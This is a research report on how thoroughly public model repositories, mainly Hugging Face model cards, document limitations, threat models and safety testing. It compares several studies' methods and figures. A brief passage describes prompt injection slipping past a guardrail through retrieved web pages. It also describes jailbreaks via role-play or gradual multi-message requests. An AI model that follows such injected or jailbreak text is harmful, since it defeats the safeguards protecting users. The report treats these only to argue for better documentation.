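# How completely public model repositories document safety-relevant limitations

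## What a model card is and what it should say about limits

A model card is a document that accompanies a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model and describes its purpose, training, test results and limits. Most people find model cards on a model hub, a public website where anyone can upload and download trained models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, displays the card on each model's landing page. People who download a stranger's model rely heavily on that page to learn where the model fails. Researchers examining these pages since 2022 have found that a great many omit the limits, though the number varies a lot with what the researcher counts as a stated limit.

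### Who uploads models and who downloads them

A model repository is the folder that holds a model's files, including its card. Wu, Yang and colleagues counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026 (*Learning From the Best*, 2026). By August the number had grown to 2.96 million, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research.

Most of these models do not come from well-known laboratories. Wu and colleagues sorted about 60,200 of the larger, older models with at least two likes by the kind of account that uploaded them. Two thirds came from accounts with no badge marking them as a company, university or other institution. Companies uploaded 16% and universities 4%.

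Not every uploader trained the model they publish. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing group of intermediaries who compress or adapt another developer's model and upload the result as a new one. Hugging Face's spring review of open-source AI (2026) puts the share of downloads going to independent developers' models at 39% in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Documentation is harder for intermediaries because they may know little about how the original model fails, and compression can change its behaviour. Wu and colleagues recommend that the card of a quantized model (one that stores its numbers at lower precision to save space) name the original model, the compression method and the expected loss of quality.

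Hugging Face counts 13 million registered users, and more than 30% of Fortune 500 companies have verified accounts. Their downloads are concentrated on very few models. Longpre and colleagues identified the 200 most-downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025, and found that these 2,875 different models made up 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face's review attributes the 49.6% to only 200 models, apparently by mistaking the weekly number for the total.) Good cards on a few thousand models would therefore cover a large part of actual use.

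However, a download doesn't mean that someone has read the model card, because programs fetch many models automatically. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a tool for running language models, whose automated tests repeatedly download a small, old model that hardly anyone uses. A developer whose script fetches a model by name may also never open its page.

### From a research proposal to a README file

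The model card began as an academic proposal by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google. Their paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), suggested that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They had in mind the datasheets that accompany electronic components, which give a part's performance under different test conditions. They also had in mind commercial face recognition, whose disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women came to light only after companies had put the systems into use.

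Their card has nine sections:

- Model Details: the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact address.
- Intended Use: the main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: the measures of performance and any decision thresholds.
- Evaluation Data: the test datasets and the reasons for choosing them.
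- Training Data: the same for the training datasets, where the developer can disclose it.
- Quantitative Analyses: test results for each factor and for combinations of factors.
- Ethical Considerations: sensitive data, risks, possible harms and steps taken against them.
- Caveats and Recommendations: remaining concerns and advice to users.

Much of this is meant to show whether a model works worse for some groups of people than for others. Mitchell and colleagues did not regard the list as exhaustive and expected developers to adapt it. They also conceded that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and doubted that cards could soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones.

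Hugging Face turned the proposal into a file format. Its *Model Cards* documentation explains that the card is the repository's README.md, a text file that begins with a block of metadata in YAML, a simple machine-readable notation. The metadata fields include the model's language, licence, training datasets, task, software library, base model and test results. The hub uses these fields to build its search filters and label the page. It displays the free text below the metadata as written.

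Hugging Face suggests a template for the free text. It revised the template in 2022 as part of its *Model Card Guidebook*, which Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the original model card proposal, co-wrote. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* goes through the template section by section and assigns the work to three roles: a developer, a project organiser, and a "sociotechnic", someone skilled at analysing how technology and society affect each other, such as a lawyer or an ethicist. One person may fill all three roles, and often has to, because many uploaders work alone.

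Hugging Face's course page *Building a model card* says that model cards are "not a requirement when publishing models", but recommends filling in as many sections as possible. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) noted that the hub does not check the content or structure of the README when someone publishes a model. An uploader can leave the file out, delete parts of the template, or let software write the card. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* now offers this last option to anyone working with a coding agent.

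### Four parts of a safety-relevant limitation

A safety-relevant limitation is a condition under which relying on a model could cause harm or leave a system unprotected. Many other limits, such as slow speed or the need for an expensive graphics card, have no bearing on safety. To cover safety-relevant limitations properly, a model card must describe four things.

**Scope limits** are the inputs, languages, subjects or tasks for which the developer did not build or test the model. Mitchell and colleagues give an example of a usable limit: "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word.

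A **failure case** is a description of a kind of input or situation in which someone has seen the model give wrong results. Unlike a scope limit, it is based on observed errors. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Its test results show that the first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", even though those comments were within the model's scope.

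A **threat model** states who might attack a system, what they can control and which attacks the defence should stop. It matters most for a guardrail model, which screens the inputs or outputs of another AI system for attacks or harmful content. If a guardrail checks what users type but not the web pages that the assistant retrieves, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page (known as prompt injection) and the guardrail will not check them. A developer who doesn't know the threat model will probably assume that the guardrail covers everything, and so won't know to add a second check.

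**Conditions of use** are what the user must do or have in place before relying on the model. The toxicity card includes one, "Not intended for fully automated moderation", which means a person has to review the decisions. Wu and colleagues mention another, from the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, which describes the model as intended for use with a separate safety checker.

Whether a reader can act on a stated limitation depends on how the card words it. Suppose a company wants a guardrail for a customer-service assistant in English and French, and reads "may produce errors" on a candidate model's card. That is true of every model, so it doesn't help the company decide whether to choose this one or what to test. If the card had "does not handle non-English prompts" instead, the company would know that it could not rely on the model for French prompts, and could pick another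 model or add a translation step before this one. But it still wouldn't know whether the model lets French attacks through or blocks harmless French questions, which are very different problems for the company. A better entry would include the direction of the error and its rate.

Some real model cards describe limits more specifically than others. Bhat and colleagues found a language model whose card described suitable inputs with little more than the phrase "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a widely used design for language models). A reader could not tell whether the model suited news, social media or transcribed speech. The card for PeopleNet, an Nvidia model that detects people, bags and faces in images, stated that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in dark lighting.

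The two standard templates cover the four parts unevenly.

| Part | Mitchell and colleagues | Hugging Face template |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Yes, "Out-of-scope use cases" | Yes, "Out-of-Scope Use" |
| Failure cases | Partly, as test results for each group or condition | Yes, under "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" |
| Threat model | No field | No field |
| Conditions of use | Partly, under decision thresholds and "Caveats and Recommendations" | Partly, under "Recommendations" |

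The Hugging Face template is the more direct of the two on failure cases. It defines a limitation as "a likely failure mode" that the user can address by following the card's recommendations. Read strictly, this definition excludes failures with no known remedy, which users most need to know about, but the instructions also request all "known or foreseeable issues".

Neither template has a field for a threat model. Mitchell and colleagues mention "adversarial testing" only near the end of their paper, as one of several transparency tools that could complement the card. The Hugging Face template comes closer. Its instructions for out-of-scope use cover foreseeable misuse, and its optional section on societal impact has questions about child safety, violence and intimate imagery. But these concern what users might do with the model, whereas a threat model describes how outsiders might attack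 it. The omission hardly matters for a model that names flowers in photographs, but it means that someone uploading a guardrail model can complete every field of either template without mentioning which attacks the model stops.

### Three levels of completeness

A claim that some percentage of cards "document limitations" can mean several things. A limitations section is *present* if its heading exists, *filled in* if the heading is followed by text other than a placeholder, and *substantive* if that text describes a specific condition and a specific failure. The PeopleNet warnings are substantive, while a section that says only "May produce errors" is filled in but not substantive.

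The gap between the first two levels can be large. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) covers a random sample of 378 non-empty Hugging Face cards from July 2022. It classifies each standard section as omitted, empty, filled with text that did not match the section's title, or filled with text that did. A heading for intended use appeared in 52.4% of the cards, but the section was empty in 31% of all the cards, so more than half of those headings had nothing under them. Counting headings would have given more than twice the number of cards that documented intended use.

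Their best category, matching text, still falls short of the substantive level, since a vague sentence about limits matches the title "Limitations". Bhat and colleagues found this problem in company cards. In one card's section on ethical considerations, the developers wrote only that they had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model. The section was on topic, but a reader could not learn from it which biases remained or whether anyone had checked for them.

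### Three ways of measuring

The easiest way to measure documentation on a large scale is a keyword search, in which software scans each card for words such as "limitation", "risk" or "misuse". Wu and colleagues ran such a search on 18 popular cards and found text about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. The cards were long, with a median of about 1,040 words, so length is a poor guide to whether a card covers these topics. A keyword search misses a limit stated in unexpected words, such as "English only", and it can count a heading with nothing under it.

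Of the three methods, only reading by hand can establish whether a section is substantive, and even careful readers have trouble agreeing on that. Bhat and colleagues examined 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and company websites. They first tried to judge how well each document covered a topic, but their raters disagreed too often, so they switched to 22 yes-or-no questions about whether the information was present. On a trial set of 15 cards, the raters then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. After the team clarified the three most disputed questions, agreement on those reached 0.73. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues reported 0.79 for their sorting of sections.

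Reading model cards by hand misses information mostly because samples are small and readers stop at the card itself. A sample of a few hundred cards provides little evidence about rare practices. In Lang Oreamuno and colleagues' sample, the 0.3% of cards with a section on ethical considerations was a single card. Bhat and colleagues generally did not follow links, although 45 of their 132 documents pointed to an academic paper without summarising its key information, and some of those papers may well discuss limits. A reader also cannot tell from the card alone whether a stated limit is accurate or whether the developer knew of others.

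The third method is to check machine-readable fields. Hugging Face supplies a structured record for every model, and software can process millions of them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) lists what these records contain: the model's name, likes, downloads, trending score, task, software library, creation date and a set of tags. The method works well for licences and training datasets, which have their own fields in the card's header. It misses whatever the uploader wrote only as prose. On Hugging Face that includes nearly everything about limits, because no documented header field covers limitations. Two models can therefore have identical records even if one card describes twenty tested failure cases and the other describes none. The nearest equivalent is a tag for models that are not suitable for all audiences, which triggers a warning before the page opens.

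## The 2022 count of 32,111 model cards

The first large count of what model cards contain dates from October 2022. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, listed all 74,970 model repositories then on Hugging Face and analysed the 32,111 that had a card. The hub now holds about 40 times as many models, so these results are only a historical baseline. Two of the authors worked for Hugging Face, and one of them wrote cards for 42 models in an experiment on downloads.

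The paper puts the share of repositories with a card at 44.2% in the text and 42.8% in a figure caption. Dividing the 32,111 cards by the 74,970 repositories gives 42.8%. Repositories with cards drew 90.5% of all downloads, so the models without cards were mostly ones that few people used.

### How software found the limitations sections

Liang and colleagues first stripped tables, code, links and images from each card, leaving plain text under headings. Developers choose their own headings, so their software searched both the heading and the text of each section for keywords, then assigned the section to a topic from Hugging Face's template, such as Training, Evaluation, Uses or Limitations.

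Keyword matching assigned a topic to 89.51% of sections. The paper presents this as evidence that the method is reliable, but the figure doesn't show how many of those topics were correct. Measuring that would require comparing them with topics assigned by a human reader, and the paper describes no such comparison.

The paper also describes no step for removing placeholder text. Some software tools create cards with all the standard headings and "More information needed" under each. A limitations section containing only that phrase would probably have counted as filled out. The reported "filled-out" rates therefore lie somewhere between the share of cards that include a section and the share in which someone has written content for it.

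| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81.0% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Developers were about four times as likely to describe how they trained a model as to describe its limitations. Effort may explain part of this gap, since developers in a Hugging Face user study named the sections on limitations and uses as the hardest to write. Among the 1,000 most-downloaded models, the limitations sections that developers did write averaged about 150 words, nearly as long as the training sections. Few cards had an environmental section, and software wrote most of those.

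The most popular models had better cards, but this advantage was mostly limited to the top 100. The limitations rate was 39.0% for the top 100 and 22.1% for the top 1,000, so models ranked from 101 to 1,000 had a rate of about 20%, only slightly above the average for all cards. The journal version of the paper, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, adds that organisations filled in the limitations section more often than individuals did.

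The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling. After adjusting for model type, Liang and colleagues estimated that it dropped by 0.28 percentage points a week, or about 15 points a year, while the share with a training section rose. They interpret this as a growing reluctance to discuss limits, but their data don't establish that. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so newcomers wrote a large part of the later cards, and the estimate doesn't adjust for who uploaded a model or whether software wrote its card. The share would also have fallen if early uploaders had kept their habits and many new uploaders with short cards had joined them.

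### What the limitations sections contained

To find out what developers wrote, Liang and colleagues split the sections into sentences and had a language model turn each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar numbers. Software then grouped the sentences, and the researchers merged related groups by hand into named themes. A section counted towards a theme if at least one of its sentences belonged to that theme.

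Limits of the data appeared in 30.1% of the filled-out limitations sections. In one example, the developers of a model trained mainly on biomedical text warned that "performance on other domains may be poorer".

Limits of the model itself appeared in 27.2% of the sections. Some were specific, such as a warning that a summarising model might ignore anything after the first 1,024 tokens, so a user with long documents would know to split them. Others were much less useful, such as a warning that a model built on BERT "may have the same biases" as BERT, without listing those biases. The 27.2% is therefore an upper estimate of how many sections had a substantive statement about the model.

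Disclaimers appeared in 11.6%. Typical ones state that a model is for demonstration only or that anyone who deploys it is responsible for the risks. Only the first kind limits how the model should be used. In the 100 most-downloaded cards, disclaimers appeared in 89.2% of limitations sections, compared with 54.0% for model limits and 51.4% for data limits. These three percentages come from fewer than 40 sections, so a few cards could shift them considerably. Still, the popular cards seem to have included disclaimers more consistently than descriptions of actual faults.

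The three themes' shares add up to 68.9%, so even if no section covered more than one theme, at least 31% of the limitations sections had no sentence in any of the three. Some of these sections may have held only placeholder text, and others may have had sentences too unusual for the software to group.

Developers can also mention limits elsewhere on the card. Among the filled-out sections on uses, 8.1% warned against particular misuses or out-of-scope uses, compared with 44.6% in the top 100. Liang and colleagues found that evaluation sections tended to give one overall score for a whole test set. Such a score can hide a high error rate for one group of people or one kind of input.

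### From cards to repositories

The 17.4% applies only to repositories that had a card, so a repository picked at random in October 2022 was much less likely to have a limitations section.

| Repositories in October 2022 | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74,970 | 100% |
| With a card | 32,111 | 42.8% |
| With a limitations section | about 5,590 | 7.5% |
| With a section naming a limit of the model itself | about 1,520 | 2.0% |

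The third row is 17.4% of 42.8%, and the fourth is 27.2% of the third. If data limits also count, the final share is between 2.2% and 4.3%, depending on how many sections mentioned both.

The calculation treats a repository without a card as having no stated limits, although its developer may have described some in a linked paper. It also ignores limits in other sections of the card, such as those on uses. Both assumptions make the result too low. The calculation also assumes that the software labelled sections and sentences correctly, and an error there could push the result either way. It counts every repository equally, however few people used it. The most popular models had better cards, so a randomly chosen download would have led to a limitations section more often than a randomly chosen repository.

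In the two lower rows, placeholder text directly inflates the 7.5% figure but should affect the 2.0% figure less, because "More information needed" doesn't describe a limitation and so should not have counted towards the theme.

A later study, *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), shows how large the placeholder problem can be. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) collected the stock phrases that software tools write into new cards and removed them before counting. One tells users that they "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model". A keyword search would count this as a statement about limitations, although it names none. With such phrases removed, only 2.2% of 456,545 ready-to-use models had documented risks or limits in June 2024.

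That compares with 7.5% of repositories in 2022. Chakraborti and colleagues note that their rate is still much lower than the earlier one when they count only models with cards. Removing placeholders may not explain the whole difference, because the two counts are 20 months apart, cover different sets of models and use different software to detect sections. But the many empty headings in Lang Oreamuno and colleagues' sample of cards also suggest that placeholders explain some of it. If limitations headings had been empty as often in October 2022 as the intended-use headings in that sample (about 59%), the 7.5% would shrink to about 3%.

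Chakraborti and colleagues also examined which developers document risks, using 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. The odds of documenting risks were about 2.5 times as high when developers had reported an evaluation. This makes sense, since a developer who has tested a model is more likely to have seen it fail. Larger teams were also more likely to document risks, but companies were no more likely to do so than other uploaders after adjustment for team size and other factors.

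Among 789 language models on a public leaderboard, the odds that a model had documented risks fell by about half with each standard deviation increase in test accuracy. The researchers suggest that competition for rank draws attention away from limitations. That is plausible, but the result is a correlation, and fewer than 70 of the models had any documented risks.

### Studies that read the cards by hand

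Four teams read cards themselves instead of relying on keywords. Bhat et al. and Lang Oreamuno et al. used cards from 2022. Pepe, Nardone et al. (2024), in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, used data from February 2023. Kadasi, Kondam et al. (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, chose only sentiment models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral, and made their selection in August 2024.

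| Study | Hugging Face cards read | Main result on limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | 50, from models with over 5,000 monthly downloads | 1 card discussed ethics or bias |
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378, at random from non-empty cards | 0.3% had a section on caveats and recommendations |
| Pepe and colleagues | 389, the most downloaded for each type of task | 18% described a possible bias |
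| Kadasi and colleagues | 500, the most downloaded sentiment models | 4% had any information on bias, risks and limitations |

The studies agree well on training data. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found a training-data heading in 57.7% of cards, but it was empty in 30.2% of all cards, which leaves 27.5% with some text. The keyword count gives a similar figure: 74.3% of cards had a training section and 32.7% of those sections described the data, so about 24% of cards did. For the more popular models, Pepe and colleagues found that 226 of 389 cards named the training data in some way. (Their summary gives this as 61%, but the counts yield 58%.)

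The results on limitations look much further apart, partly because the teams measured different things. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sorted sections by the headings of the original model card proposal, which has no "Limitations" section. Limits described under a heading about intended use would have been counted as intended use. Their 0.3% means that almost no developers used the section the proposal set aside for remaining concerns, so it doesn't contradict the 17.4% from the keyword count.

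Pepe and colleagues looked only for bias, which is one kind of limitation. Two people read each card and agreed very closely on whether it described a bias (Cohen's kappa of 0.91). The 18% figure is an average over very different models. None of the 62 cards for reinforcement-learning models, which learn by trial and error in a simulated environment, mentioned bias, and excluding them raises the share to 22%.

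Some of the bias statements were excellent. The card of a popular sentiment model reports that the model rates a sentence saying a film was shot in France as positive with a probability of 0.89, but the probability falls to 0.08 if the country is Afghanistan. This is a real failure case, and users can repeat the test with other countries. The card of the language model OPT-125M mentioned only limitations "in terms of bias and safety", but Pepe and colleagues counted both cards as describing bias.

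Their 18% is harder to reconcile with the single card that Bhat and colleagues found among 50. If 18% of popular cards had discussed bias, the chance of finding at most one in a random sample of 50 would be less than one in a thousand. The cards may have changed between the two studies. Bhat and colleagues' data are from 2022, and Hugging Face staff were writing cards for popular models in November of that year. The two teams may also have set different thresholds for what counts as a discussion.

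The two studies also disagree about popularity. Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference between 20 cards from the 100 most-downloaded models and 30 cards from the next 270, whereas Liang and colleagues found a large advantage for the top 100. Bhat and colleagues could easily have missed such an advantage because their sample was small. At Liang and colleagues' rates, about 8 of the 20 top cards and 6 of the 30 others would have had a limitations section, and a gap of that size in so few cards can arise by chance.

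Bhat and colleagues give more information about where good cards came from. Besides the 50 Hugging Face cards, they read 28 from companies, 24 from GitHub (a site for sharing software) and 30 GitHub README files that didn't mention model cards. Across all 132 documents, 32% described uses to avoid and 35% discussed ethics or bias, but fewer than 10% had measurements to support that discussion. The company and GitHub cards were generally the most complete, while the Hugging Face cards covered about as much as the README files.

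This suggests that displaying a README under the label "Model card" did little to change what developers wrote. It doesn't show that companies document all their models well, because the researchers found the company cards by searching for the words "model card" and would have missed a company that published a model without one.

Kadasi and colleagues provide the most recent hand-read figures, which are also the bleakest. Four people checked each of the 500 cards against 39 items in Hugging Face's template. They gave partial credit if the information was in another section or a linked paper, but 96% of cards still had nothing on bias, risks and limitations, and 99% had nothing on out-of-scope use. However, the first 100 models accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads in the group from which the researchers chose the 500, so the results mainly describe small models with almost no users.

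They also tested the models, which none of the other hand-reading teams did. The models' average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best result) was 0.41 on 1,000 Reddit comments, compared with the average of 0.74 that developers had reported on their cards. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, since the human labellers often disagreed about the comments. Still, users would want to know about such a large drop on informal text before choosing a model, and nearly all the cards lacked a section where developers could have disclosed it.

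### What has changed since

Nearly every popular model now has a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. There is less sign of progress in documenting limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found the technical-limitations field filled in for 16.74% of 97,940 models, close to the 17.4% reported in 2022, though the two figures come from different methods and sets of models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards for depth and found that many mentioned limitations but few described them in any detail.

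## The 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026

On 11 January 2026, Sungwon Chae and colleagues collected the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. They describe the results in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its code and training data are public. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other developers adapt to their own tasks. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can hardly monitor or stop what they do with it, so the card is one of the developer's few chances to influence its use.

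| What the researchers looked for | Models | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| A model card in any form | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| "Safety-specific fields" | 376 | 75.2% |
| A reference to an acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

An acceptable use policy is a list of things that the developer forbids users to do with the model.

The 75.2% measures something much weaker than the presence of a limitations section, so it is not directly comparable to the 39.0% of the top 100 cards that had one in 2022.

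### What counted as a safety field

The paper does not define "safety-specific fields". It describes only one measure of safety content, a keyword search, so a card probably counted if it contained at least one keyword. Chae and colleagues add that safety information is often buried in a general README, so a "field" need not be a labelled section.

The paper's keywords are based on a 2024 risk profile for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The profile has 12 categories of risk, and the paper's appendix lists the search words for each. Some are specific, such as "malware", "disinformation" and "hallucinat*" (the asterisk stands for any ending), but others are common in model cards that have nothing to do with safety.

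| Risk category | Keyword | Harmless text that would match |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | capabilit* | "strong reasoning capabilities" |
| Information security | availability | "availability of the weights" |
| Environmental impacts | environment* | "create a Python environment" |
| Obscene or abusive content | synthetic | "trained on synthetic data" |
| Human-AI configuration | interact* | "try the interactive demo" |

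Information security was the most common category, with matches in 288 cards, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, with 256. The word "capabilities" counts towards both categories, so the CBRN matches are far more likely to come from developers advertising what their models can do than from statements about CBRN dangers. Harmful bias came third, with 183 cards. "Bias" is a better keyword, although it can also refer to a neural network parameter.

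The list also omits "limitation", "risk", "misuse", "out of scope" and "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). A warning like the one on Nvidia's PeopleNet card, about small, hidden or dimly lit objects, could easily contain none of the keywords, whereas a claim of "state-of-the-art capabilities" matches two categories. The search therefore misses some warnings and counts some text that isn't a warning, but "capabilities" is so common in model cards that the total is probably far too high.

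Even a match on a good keyword is weak evidence of a documented limitation. The word "bias" appears in a table of error rates for different groups of people, which would show a user where the model fails, but it also appears in statements that would not, such as "we did not test for bias" and "this model reduces bias".

### General warnings without tests

Chae and colleagues also found that developers frequently rely on broad safety disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", and leave out how they tested the model, which failures they saw, and under what conditions its safety gets worse.

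Suppose a school wants to use an open-weight model as a homework helper. A general warning doesn't help it decide, but a test protocol would show whether the developer had tried the kinds of questions teenagers ask, and a list of observed failures would show which subjects need a filter. The test conditions matter because a model that refuses a direct request for something dangerous may comply if the user presents it as a role-play or works up to it over several messages. A developer who tested only direct requests could honestly report a high refusal rate, and the school would overestimate the model's safety. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose has separate lines for these kinds of request.

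A weakness of their finding is that they quantify it only as "frequently." The keyword search couldn't have produced a number because it can't distinguish a disclaimer from a test result.

The *AI Transparency Atlas* provides better evidence on depth. In it, Akhmadillo Mamirov, Faiaz Azmain and Hanyu Wang graded 100 Hugging Face model cards in 11 categories. They used "detailed" for cards that contained specifics, measurements or something a reader could act on, "mentioned only" for cards that contained only superficial statements, and "absent" for cards that contained nothing on the category.

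More than 90% of the cards mentioned the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, about 60% mentioned bias, and about the same share mentioned out-of-scope use. These rates include superficial mentions. The 65% is fairly close to Chae and colleagues' 75.2%. Mamirov and colleagues found that many cards mentioned bias and safety evaluation but few gave details, as was also the case for limitations.

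The 100 cards may not be typical, because Mamirov and colleagues chose them to cover a variety of model types and sizes and don't describe a random draw. They write that several important categories fell below 50%, but their text gives a figure below 50% for only one, interpretability, at about 20%.

The 100 cards had 947 different section names between them. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and even licence information appeared under eight. A program that looks for a few standard headings will miss some of this information, and a person comparing two models may have to read both cards in full.

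Wu and colleagues searched 18 popular model cards for keywords in a study of what makes models popular. They drew ten cards from the most-downloaded group and ten from the most-liked group, with two cards in both. Seventeen cards had a code example and 16 linked to a paper, while 12 had text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

If the 18 cards were a random sample, the true share among popular models could be between about 41% and 87%. It is probably towards the lower end, because the 18 cards were more than twice as long as the typical popular card. Cards that described only the intended use also counted, so the share that state a limitation must be the same or lower.

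Chae and colleagues also note that developers rarely disclose in a standard way which other models they used in training. Developers often train a model on text written by another model, or use another model to grade its answers. The new model can pick up the other model's behaviours, including what it refuses to do. Without this disclosure, a user who wants to check for inherited failures may not know which other model to look up.

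### Acceptable use policies

Of the 106 cards that refer to an acceptable use policy, 89 belong to models with a custom licence that contains the policy, such as Meta's licence for its Llama models. The other 17 are for Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy.

The count leaves out the 96 models in the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Including Qwen would raise the share of models with a policy from 21.2% to 40.4%. The lower figure is the better measure of documentation, since a person who reads only the card won't learn that the policy exists.

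Most of the 500 models (61.4%) have a permissive licence, usually Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allows nearly any use of the model. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate policy restricting use conflicts with such a licence, because the licence already permits the restricted uses.

A policy also serves a different purpose from a statement of limitations. All five policies that Chae and colleagues compare forbid users to cause harm, break the law or deceive people. A user who obeys every rule can still come to harm if the model gives a wrong answer. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion is closer to a scope limit, because it restricts medical and legal uses. But such a restriction doesn't describe what goes wrong when the model is used for medicine, or how often.

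### Whether popular models have better cards

Chae and colleagues compared each model's downloads with the number of governance-related keywords on its card, their measure of documentation depth. They found no meaningful relationship. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² below 0.01), whichever type of curve they fitted. Documentation for widely used models from DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI ranged from sparse to extensive.

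This seems to contradict the 2022 count, in which the top 100 models were more than twice as likely as the average model to have a limitations section. Cards for the top 100 were also longer. Liang and colleagues found that they averaged 521 words, compared with 384 for the top 1,000 and 191 for all cards.

Both results can be right, because Chae and colleagues only compared very popular models with each other. The hub had about 2.6 million models in early 2026, so the top 500 were about 0.02% of them. The same share of the hub in October 2022 would have been 14 models. If the main difference is between popular and obscure models, a sample of only popular models can't show it. Within the top 500, download counts also depend on things unrelated to the card, such as how many automated tests fetch the model.

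Measuring depth by counting keywords may also have hidden a relationship. If much of the count comes from words like "capabilities", it measures depth poorly, which makes any real correlation look weaker.

Other researchers have compared a much wider range of models. Wu and colleagues compared the most-downloaded 10% of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) covers the 15,000 most popular models and compares the documentation of the top 1,000 with that of the bottom 1,000. In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the contents of 123,013 cards for generative models into eight standard fields, then scored each card's completeness.

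| Study | Models compared | Relationship with downloads or popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Top 100 and all 32,111 with cards | Limitations section in 39.0% and 17.4% |
| *What do we know about Hugging Face?* | Top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 of 15,000 | Significantly better documentation at the top |
| Zhang and colleagues | 123,013 generative models | Rank correlation of 0.285 with completeness |
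| Wu and colleagues | Top 10% and bottom 80% of 66,909 | Median card of 451 and 234 words |
| Chae and colleagues | Only the top 500 | R² below 0.01 |

Kadasi and colleagues also studied 500 models, but theirs were sentiment models that ranged from very popular to rarely downloaded. Across that range, the better-documented models were more popular.

More-downloaded models tend to have more complete cards, but the relationship is fairly weak. The rank correlation is 0.285, so downloads account for about 8% of the variation in how the cards rank for completeness. In Wu and colleagues' data, a randomly chosen popular model's card would be longer than a randomly chosen unpopular model's card about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A high download count is therefore weak evidence that a particular card is thorough.

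Popularity is an even weaker reason to assume that a model's card covers safety. Much of the extra length in popular cards comes from code examples, links and citations. Wu and colleagues didn't measure limitations sections in their large sample. Zhang and colleagues found that the safety and ethics fields contributed almost nothing to the completeness of model cards, and that text-generation models, which made up 79% of their sample, tended to have less complete cards than other models. Their sample includes only models with a linked research paper, so a random sample of the hub might look different.

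Chakraborti and colleagues found that, among 7,092 models with public training data, those with more likes were slightly more likely to have documented risks, even after adjusting for team size, model size and other factors. Among the 789 of these models that appeared on a leaderboard, they found no significant association. This fits the idea that the relationship fades within a select group, but the sample of 789 may also have been too small to detect a small effect.

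These comparisons don't show whether good cards attract users or popular models get more attention from their developers. Liang and colleagues tested this with an experiment in November 2022, in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 fairly popular models that had a very short card or none. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, and used 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. The new cards were followed by a moderate increase in downloads, so documentation may explain a small part of some models' popularity. The experiment doesn't show whether the limitations sections contributed, because each model received a whole card at once. The employee took 40 minutes on average to write a card of about 600 words, which is enough time to describe known limits but not to test a model for new ones.

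### Why the developer matters more

Chae and colleagues found that the number of safety keywords in a model's card depended more on who made the model than on how popular it was. Cards from Meta and Google had many, while Qwen cards had few. When the researchers converted the text of each card into numbers that represent its meaning, cards from the same developer tended to cluster.

The likely reason is that a large developer releases a model in several sizes and versions and reuses most of the text across their cards. The 96 Qwen cards are therefore closer to a few decisions by one company than to 96 separate ones. Whether a card discusses safety depends on the company's template, lawyers and safety staff, and these don't change when one version gets more downloads than another.

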